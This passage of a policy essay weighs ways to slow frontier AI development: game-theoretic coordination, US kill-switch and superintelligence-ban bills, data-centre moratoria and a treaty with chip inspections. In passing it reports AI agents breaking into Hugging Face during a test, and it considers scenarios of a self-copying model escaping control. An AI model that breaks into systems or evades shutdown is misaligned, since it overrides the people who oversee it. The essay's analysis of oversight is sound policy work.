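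Common knowledge removes this problem. Both sides know that both are worried, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create common knowledge because everyone who hears it can see that the others heard it too. Separate private briefings can't, because an advocate could convince ten chief executives one at a time and leave each expecting the other nine to carry on. In practice, developers could hold back without full common knowledge, since a company at 0.6 needs only slightly better than even odds that its rival will do the same.

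Some of the necessary statements are already public. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These are the preferences of players in a coordination game, but they are easy to express, and a company that intends to build gains by persuading its rival to abstain. With an estimate of 0.2, B gets 5 instead of −3 if A believes a false promise. With an estimate of 0.5, B still gains from the false promise if it has decided to build, getting −1 instead of −6.

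Each side therefore needs to see what the other is doing as well as hear what it believes. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms raise the risk of a shared disaster as they advance, and either can stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, they never go past a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, racing until disaster strikes also becomes an equilibrium. But when each firm suspects that the other might never stop, faster news can be harmful over some range, because it makes waiting for proof less risky, and each may keep going until the other has visibly stopped.

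AI companies can hide much of their progress, because their strongest models may run internally for months before release. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer delay before release makes restraint harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk, because a firm that races in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, track their internal progress.

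Sceptics of agreements think secrecy is the decisive problem. The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them and can retaliate if attacked, but could not retaliate in the same way against a rival that had secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it. The post replies that a coordination game doesn't require retaliation, since neither side wants to build once it is sure that the other won't. That answers the claim that restraint is irrational, but restraint then depends entirely on each side being sure about the other, which for governments means treaty verification.

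Strong fear of catastrophe can even weaken an agreement that relies on threats. In one scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), resuming the race at the start of a pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leading side would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. About six months of safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat credible. At the scenario's baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold, but only until about month ten.

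### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost C. Drawing on expert surveys, they assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while a pausing state has none. Racing also improves a state's odds of winning, but by less when σ, a measure of technological uncertainty, is larger.

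Let L be a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ be the boost from racing. The state will join a pause if its rival also pauses when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)L − 1.

These formulas give the following thresholds for C, where 1 means that losing control is as bad as a safe win is good.

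| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88 percent chance of winning, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Its follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Equal states, shown in the first row, race if the cost is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a coordination game, called Trust. Above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does, which is called Safe Harmony. A large lead makes a fourth case possible, called Subversion. If both states in the last two rows put the cost at 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to overtake it. The follower is then the one to persuade, even though the leader is closer to building the dangerous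 system.

Anyone who thinks losing control could mean extinction would easily put its cost above 1.6, so the model supports the claim that a joint moratorium can be in a state's interest. But the model's pause is more attractive than a real moratorium would be. Both states keep their chance of winning, and whichever wins is certain to stay in control. A real moratorium would delay the prize for both states and might not make the eventual system safe, so governments would probably need to be more worried than the table suggests.

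Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite the 2023 pause letter, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. These are good evidence of concern, but they do not show how a president would weigh loss of control against falling behind China. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and even they think competition still dominates.

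### Where the two-player picture misleads

Adding more players makes restraint harder. If A needs to be 80 percent confident that nobody else will build, and its rivals decide independently, it has to be about 93 percent confident that each rival will hold back if there are three, and nearly 98 percent if there are nine. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach their goal. This is a reason to favour fewer frontier developers, although that would also concentrate power.

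Some developers may not want joint restraint. In Grace's games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so racing never benefits them both. But if AI cures diseases and makes both sides richer, they may prefer that both build. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game where both could benefit this way. Two unsafe players earned 2 each per round, and two safe players earned 1 each. The safe pair earned more over the whole game only if the maximum risk of ruin was above about 13 percent. A chief executive who puts the risk at 3 percent and expects enormous benefits isn't being forced to race by competitors, so better verification would not slow them down, though evidence of greater danger might.

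The people making the decisions also have private interests. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. For someone who thinks that way, the gain from winning may be nearly as large as the loss from disaster, which moves the threshold back towards 50 percent. Politicians also have elections to win. Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making developers liable for unsafe deployment and requiring the winner to share the prize. That could influence leaders whom no argument about risk would persuade, as long as they expect courts and governments to survive to enforce it.

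The hardest objection to dismiss is that rivals may have different values. Someone who expects a rival to impose a tyranny has more reason to race than Grace's numbers imply. A worse loss does not change the lower threshold, because nobody loses if both abstain, but it raises the trust required. If losing to B left A 20 units worse off instead of 10, A would have to be 70 percent confident in B's restraint at a p of 0.6, up from 50 percent.

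Even then, racing may not be the best response. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which the rival puts all its effort into capabilities and is more likely to misuse a victory, while unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. If the careful side puts all its effort into safety, it gives up its 50 percent chance of winning. That is still the better choice in her example, because half of the careful side's safety work carries over to the rival. The result depends on that fraction, which Grace chose for illustration, and a rival in a hurry might ignore safety research that slowed it down.

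## Laws, government powers and treaties that could slow development

A law can slow all AI companies at once, so that none loses ground to its rivals by slowing down alone. Governments can step in when a developer buys chips, before it trains a model, before it sells one, or after a model has done harm.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Whom it binds | How it slows development | Main way around it |
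|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A finished model | Companies that sell or publish models in the country | Delays revenue and makes risky projects a worse bet | Using the model in-house |
| Pause or ban on development | A training run above a set size, or a listed capability | Anyone who develops models in the country | Stops the work itself | Training below the threshold, or abroad |
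| Limits on chips and data centres | Construction or a purchase | Data-centre operators and chip sellers | Slows the growth of compute | Better algorithms, existing chips, foreign sites |
| Liability | Harm to somebody | Companies that a court can reach | Makes haste more expensive | Bankruptcy, or harm that nobody can trace |
| Export controls | A transfer to foreigners | Exporters directly, foreign developers indirectly | Slows rivals abroad | Smuggling, rented computing, home-made chips |

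Members of Congress have introduced several of these kinds of bills, but none had become law by the start of December 2026. Any still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Approval before release

The United States already has something close to approval before release, although Congress never voted for it. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers will find such requests hard to refuse after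 seeing the government force a competitor to withdraw its models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the two models were so good at hacking that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against them. Export law is an awkward fit because it controls which foreigners may receive a technology, and a model that is dangerous when foreigners use it may be just as dangerous when Americans do.

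The withdrawal probably did not slow development. It took two products off the market for 19 days but did not halt training, and in November Anthropic released a model that scored above Epoch AI's existing trend. A longer review might not do much more. If a company finishes a stronger model every four months and each one has to wait 30 days for approval, customers get each model a month late but still get a new one every four months. The company's researchers still start work on the next model on schedule.

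Release controls can slow development indirectly by delaying the revenue that pays for compute and by keeping trailing developers from training on a new model's answers. If the reviewer can refuse permission altogether, a company may decide not to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it might never sell. However, a company that can't serve customers with a new model can use the spare chips for research. The AI Futures Project's proposal is meant to prevent this by requiring developers to use a minimum share of their compute for outside customers. Release controls also matter less as AI systems do more of the research, because a developer can then gain a lot from a model it never sells.

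Congress has considered making testing mandatory. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme for the most powerful models within 90 days and fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part, according to LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938*. The Senate referred the bill to committee in September 2025. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. These measures would give the government more information about what developers are doing, but a developer could comply with all of them without delaying a training run.

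### A switch for models already in use

The AI Kill Switch Act concerns models that are already running. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The largest developers would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A slowdown here means running one system at reduced capacity, which would not necessarily slow the development of better ones.

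Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices, and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a new model for its first months on sale, unless regulators treated it as a version of an older product. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have applied, because the breach began in a test of this kind, with a model OpenAI had not released.

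The penalties are also small relative to the revenue of the most important companies. The maximum is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for a company that ignores an emergency order. A system that earns $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, so its owner might find it cheaper to defy a shutdown order than to obey it. A system that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, which is less than even the lower maximum penalty.

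Bill Gates objects to AI kill switches. He told NBC that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and he would prefer mandatory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He may be right about today's systems, but a switch should be installed before anyone needs it. It would also need monitoring to be useful, since nobody will use a switch without noticing that something is wrong.

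Not all the bill's supporters want AI to slow down. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, called the bill "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate", because customers would trust AI with more if somebody could stop it. I think that is a fair description, because the bill could limit the damage from a dangerous model but would slow development only if a shutdown order forced a company to fix a problem before training a stronger model.

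Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a similar bill on September 16, but Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends, but at the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help him if he has to reintroduce it.

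### Pausing and banning development

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would intervene much earlier. The ban that Sanders and Casar first announced included systems that match people. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text they introduced on September 23 instead covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and keeps the clause on disempowering humanity.

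Another provision makes the ban much wider than this definition suggests. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that the bill would outlaw models frontier developers already have. Reason is a libertarian magazine and its article is critical of the bill, but the sponsors' statement makes this conclusion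 hard to dispute.

The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A lot would depend on who ran the department. A president who disliked the department could leave posts empty, which would prolong the pause, while one who wanted the pause over could fill the posts quickly and accept weak rules.

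The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Developers can't always predict what a training run will produce, so the threat of prison could deter them from projects that would have turned out to be legal.

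Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, urged the Senate to create an AI agency in 2023 and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of the announcement, he called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thought the proposal was naive about how hard it is to measure AI capabilities, and that authoritarians could game the rules. He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would let developers build more capable systems once they could show an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align, control and oversee them.

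The two approaches might have the same effect for a long time, because Aguirre's wording is also a ban if nobody can provide high assurance. But an authority could approve a system when the evidence was good enough, whereas lifting the Sanders and Casar ban would take an act of Congress. Marcus's version gives companies a reason to invest in safety, since safety would let them return to the market, but also a reason to pressure the authority. His complaint that the ban is unilateral has some merit, although the bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban and to support it with export controls.

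A more general objection is that regulators don't understand AI well enough to write good rules. Grace replies that crude rules can still slow things down. Obstructing a technology takes much less knowledge than steering it towards good uses, as the American ban on strep A vaccine trials showed. The limit of 10^25 operations is crude because it measures how much calculation went into a model. It would stop some harmless projects and miss a dangerous model trained efficiently, but it would still hold up the largest training runs.

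Her reply works less well over time, because developers keep needing less compute for the same capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest of these rates, a capability that takes 10^25 operations when the pause begins would take about 3.3 × 10^24 a year later, and a developer could then reach it without breaking the limit. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, which requires some of the knowledge that a crude rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

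The bill is before the Senate as S. 5493, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. The new bill would need to define the term, because Reason found that the existing bill uses it once and never defines it.

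### Data centres and compute overhang

A government can also limit the computing hardware used for AI. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate, which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Without the limit on upgrades, an operator could replace old chips with faster ones in the same building. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the high-powered racks or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and issue subpoenas.

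The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release and expressly ended the moratorium. Those laws would also have to prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, protect household electricity bills and the climate, give communities a veto over new data centres, and guarantee union jobs. These conditions give many groups a reason to support the bill. They could also prolong the pause long after everyone was satisfied about safety, or allow it to end through a deal on electricity prices that did nothing for safety.

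Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Senate referred the moratorium bill to its Commerce Committee in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to an Associated Press report carried in WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

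If American sites can't expand, developers may build abroad, so the bill would prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without comparable laws. This could work, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and a company can't quickly move a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars. But China makes some chips of its own, and the ban would make smuggling more profitable. Researchers can also move more easily than data centres, and if enough leading ones went to a country with chips and no moratorium, the United States would have less control over what they built.

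Any pause that leaves chip production or research running builds up a compute overhang. Suppose a government bans only large training runs for one year. If total computing capacity doubles every nine months, the rate Epoch AI found for quarterly additions, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, over the year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third in that time, developers end the pause with the equivalent of about 7.6 times the compute they started with. At the same rates, a two-year pause would leave them with about 57 times as much.

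Without the pause, developers would have made the same progress through a series of models, each giving testers a chance to find problems before the next. After it, they could attempt all of that progress in a single step. This is a serious drawback, particularly if the main benefit of a pause is meant to be safety research on increasingly capable models. But an overhang doesn't cancel the delay. In this example, nobody reaches a given capability earlier than without the pause, unless the end of the pause sets off a fiercer race. The growth figures are also probably too high, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training.

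The size of the overhang depends on what the government pauses. A moratorium on data centres would hold back hardware but not algorithms, so the overhang after one year would be a factor of about 3 instead of 7.6. Restricting research as well would reduce it further. A government could also raise the limit on training runs in steps, so that developers had to build and test intermediate models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a department that approves plans before development. The department could use that power to enforce these steps, though it would have to resist pressure from companies that had waited a year or more.

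### Liability and export controls

Liability can delay a release without forbidding it, because a company that expects to pay for the harm its models cause may decide to wait. Suppose releasing a model today carries a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion in damage, and another month of testing would remove that risk. A company that would have to pay in full faces an expected bill of $200 million, and it should wait if a month's delay costs less than that.

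Liability deters less as the harm gets larger, because no company can pay out more than it owns. A disaster that costs $20 trillion is no worse for shareholders than one that just bankrupts the company, and a severe enough catastrophe would leave no courts to hear claims. Victims may also be unable to show which model an attacker used. An American judgment has little effect on a foreign developer with no assets in the United States, even if Americans are running its open-weight model. Liability therefore suits common, traceable harms. It could slow a careless release, but it is a poor way to stop a company willing to risk the whole business to beat its competitors.

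Export controls on chips slow foreign developers but not the leading American ones, which might even have more chips to buy as a result. But the controls could support a domestic slowdown by making foreign rivals take longer to catch up. Smuggling weakens them, and Barnett adds that smuggled chips leave few formal records, which also makes AI harder to monitor later. Foreign companies can sometimes rent computing power they are not allowed to buy. Controls may also hurt diplomacy, since a government that believes they are meant to keep it behind has less reason to trust an offer to slow down together.

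### A treaty with inspections

Even a perfect domestic law can slow development only until foreign developers catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that a pause by the United States alone might delay development by about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they thought it might last a couple of years. In response, they drafted a treaty, which they published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and share his view that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe.

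The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller runs freely. The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and low even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could train either of them again, though people could keep using existing models.

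Neither side would trust the other's word, so most of the agreement concerns verification:

1. Governments find existing AI chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
2. They move the chips into monitored facilities. Nobody may keep a cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
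3. They track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few factories make them.
4. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later take over some of this work.
5. Governments interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence to detect forbidden research. Inspectors also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

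A rough calculation shows why the limit is 16 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, which is realistic, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. But 100 such clusters working together with perfect efficiency could do it in about two weeks. Training across scattered sites is less efficient, but companies are getting better at it. If they get good enough, inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters.

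The restrictions on research are the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because better algorithms would undermine the limits on compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and so escape monitoring. At Barnett's highest estimate, a sixtyfold improvement each year, this would take about 14 months. A treaty that limited only hardware might therefore fail before safety researchers had finished their work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. This would make the research limits easier to monitor than they sound, though governments would have to keep watch on those people because of what they know.

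The common objection that rules like these bind only careful companies is weak within one country, where criminal law also applies to careless companies and inspectors can visit them. It is much stronger between countries, because inspections can expose a secret project but can't stop a government that breaks the agreement openly. To stop such a government, the draft relies on export controls and sanctions and, if those fail, on other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Barnett says more explicitly that this could mean military force. A treaty that depended on that threat could start a war.

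Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the treaty would give up beneficial AI, end the American lead, hurt financial markets, risk exposing secrets and create tools that authoritarian governments could abuse. They consider the alternative worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could hold unrivalled power. The halt could last for decades and would end only when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might require years of proven success in alignment research. Someone who thinks the risk is small, or that five years would be enough, has good reason to want a weaker agreement.

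The governments that would have to lead the coalition don't appear close to agreeing. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said the United States would keep its lead over China, Roll Call reported. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that week. Sanders urged the two leaders to negotiate limits on AI, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Companies in both countries have released stronger models since then, so the visit did not halt development.

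Beijing's position is less clear. China signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and in November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement commits China to slowing development. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they proposed starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. Trump's speech suggests that the American government, at least, is still not worried enough.

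### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, argues that if governments wait for political support, they may no longer be able to restrain AI by the time they decide to. He describes 15 ways this might happen and judges how reversible each would be.

| How hard it would be to reverse | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; a model that can survive and copy itself without people gets loose |
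| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to find; many more factories make them; training works across small, scattered clusters; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries |
| Reversible | Owners tamper with chip monitors; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody will punish violations |

Much of his argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights take up about a terabyte, roughly a laptop's storage, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. A government that acts before training has to watch a limited number of large data centres, but if it waits until afterwards it may have to watch every small cluster that could run the model.

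The prospect of a treaty could also make the problem worse, because a state that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and hide some of them, perhaps at military sites where it would refuse inspections. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. This precedent is encouraging, although missiles are easier to count than chips.

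It may already be partly too late for a treaty. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop one that could cause catastrophic harm directly. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Some current models might therefore meet Barnett's definition. The draft treaty lets people run existing models on the assumption that they are safe. If running them is enough to speed up AI research, a treaty would also have to regulate how people use them, and it could do little about open-weight models already downloaded.

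Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He therefore wants governments to act early, but this uncertainty also makes his argument hard to test, since a sceptic could say that the point has already passed or is decades away. Most of what he recommends would be useful in either case. Governments would track chips and require new ones to report their location, steer small buyers towards cloud computing, keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and make developers report their models' capabilities. The United States and China could exchange the locations of their major data centres. These steps would hardly slow AI by themselves, but they would cost much less than a pause. Tracking chips looks the most urgent, because a government can write stricter rules later but may never find hardware that nobody recorded.

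## Public awareness campaigns

An awareness campaign tries to get more members of the public to vote, march, sign petitions or refuse to work for AI companies. It slows AI development only if several steps succeed. People have to see the message, understand it and believe it. The issue then needs enough salience, meaning that it affects how they vote or act, and not only how they answer polls. They have to act, and a legislator or company has to change a decision in response. Campaigners can easily count views and signatures, so they know most about the steps furthest from an actual slowdown, such as a delayed training run.

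### From hearing about the risk to believing it

Most Americans have already encountered the idea that AI could be dangerous. CBS News' September 2026 poll *Will AI harm humans?* found that most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, although they are optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

Campaigners may not deserve much of the credit. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 pause letter, that year's statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, and Britain's AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

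A longer argument can shift beliefs, at least in the short term. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, raised counterarguments, and the audience filled in the same survey before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent an hour later. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. Estimates changed most among people who had heard only a little about the subject, by 12 points on average. Of the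 ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The study had no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote it. People who choose to attend a talk with that title are also unusual. For comparison, AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Some attendees may have raised their answers because they had just listened for an hour to a speaker who wanted them to. The result is reasonable evidence that newcomers find the argument persuasive when they hear it in full. It doesn't show whether they still believed it a month later, or whether any of them acted on it.

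### Why a majority in a poll is weak pressure

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent thought it was too fast and 8 percent too slow. Another 27 percent thought it was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. A CBS poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

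These large majorities think AI is moving too fast, but when voters have to choose one issue, they mostly choose something else. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on the day of the November midterms, found that about four in ten voters considered the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including immigration and AI. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI has probably risen since then, given the events of 2026, but it would have had to rise a long way to become a top concern.

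Even people who expect a catastrophe may not think about it much. *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay on communicating AI risk, cites an older survey in which 22 percent of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Yet 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. So at least half of those who took extinction seriously did not worry a lot about AI day to day.

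Politicians have to care about how many people would change their votes over an issue, and the less popular side in a poll can have more of these voters. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters whose opinions match the AP-NORC results. About 64,000 think AI is developing too fast and 8,000 too slowly. If 2 percent of the first group would switch candidates over AI, a candidate who wants to speed up development loses 1,280 votes. If 20 percent of the second group would switch, perhaps because they work in the industry, a candidate who wants to slow it down loses 1,600. The 2 and 20 percent are invented for illustration. A campaign in this district would gain more by raising the 2 percent to 4 than by persuading a few thousand more people that AI is moving too fast.

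Worried voters also have trouble finding a party to vote for on this issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent thought neither party could do a good job. Some see no way to act. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

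### Extinction, jobs or children

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, posted a proposal called *How to mobilize people on AI risk* on the funding site Manifund. It uses the term "mobilization gap" for the gap between concern and action. Campaigners disagree about how to close it. Some want to lead with extinction because they fear it most, while others would rather start with harms that people can already see.

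The tests so far favour the second group. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and were worst or second-worst for most demographic groups.

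This method ranks messages well but doesn't reliably measure their effects. A message can finish last and still persuade people, and nobody in the study had to act on a preference. Trippenbach and his co-authors also work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, and they had argued for this conclusion before running the test. Their own focus groups complicate the conclusion, because participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to those jobs with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

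Social Change Lab ran a stronger test in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants also signed a petition for AI regulation during the trial. Extinction was a weak message in both tests, but the best alternative differed, partly because the American test left out the environment. The environmental message might also divide Americans, since Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want the government to prioritise environmental harm from AI.

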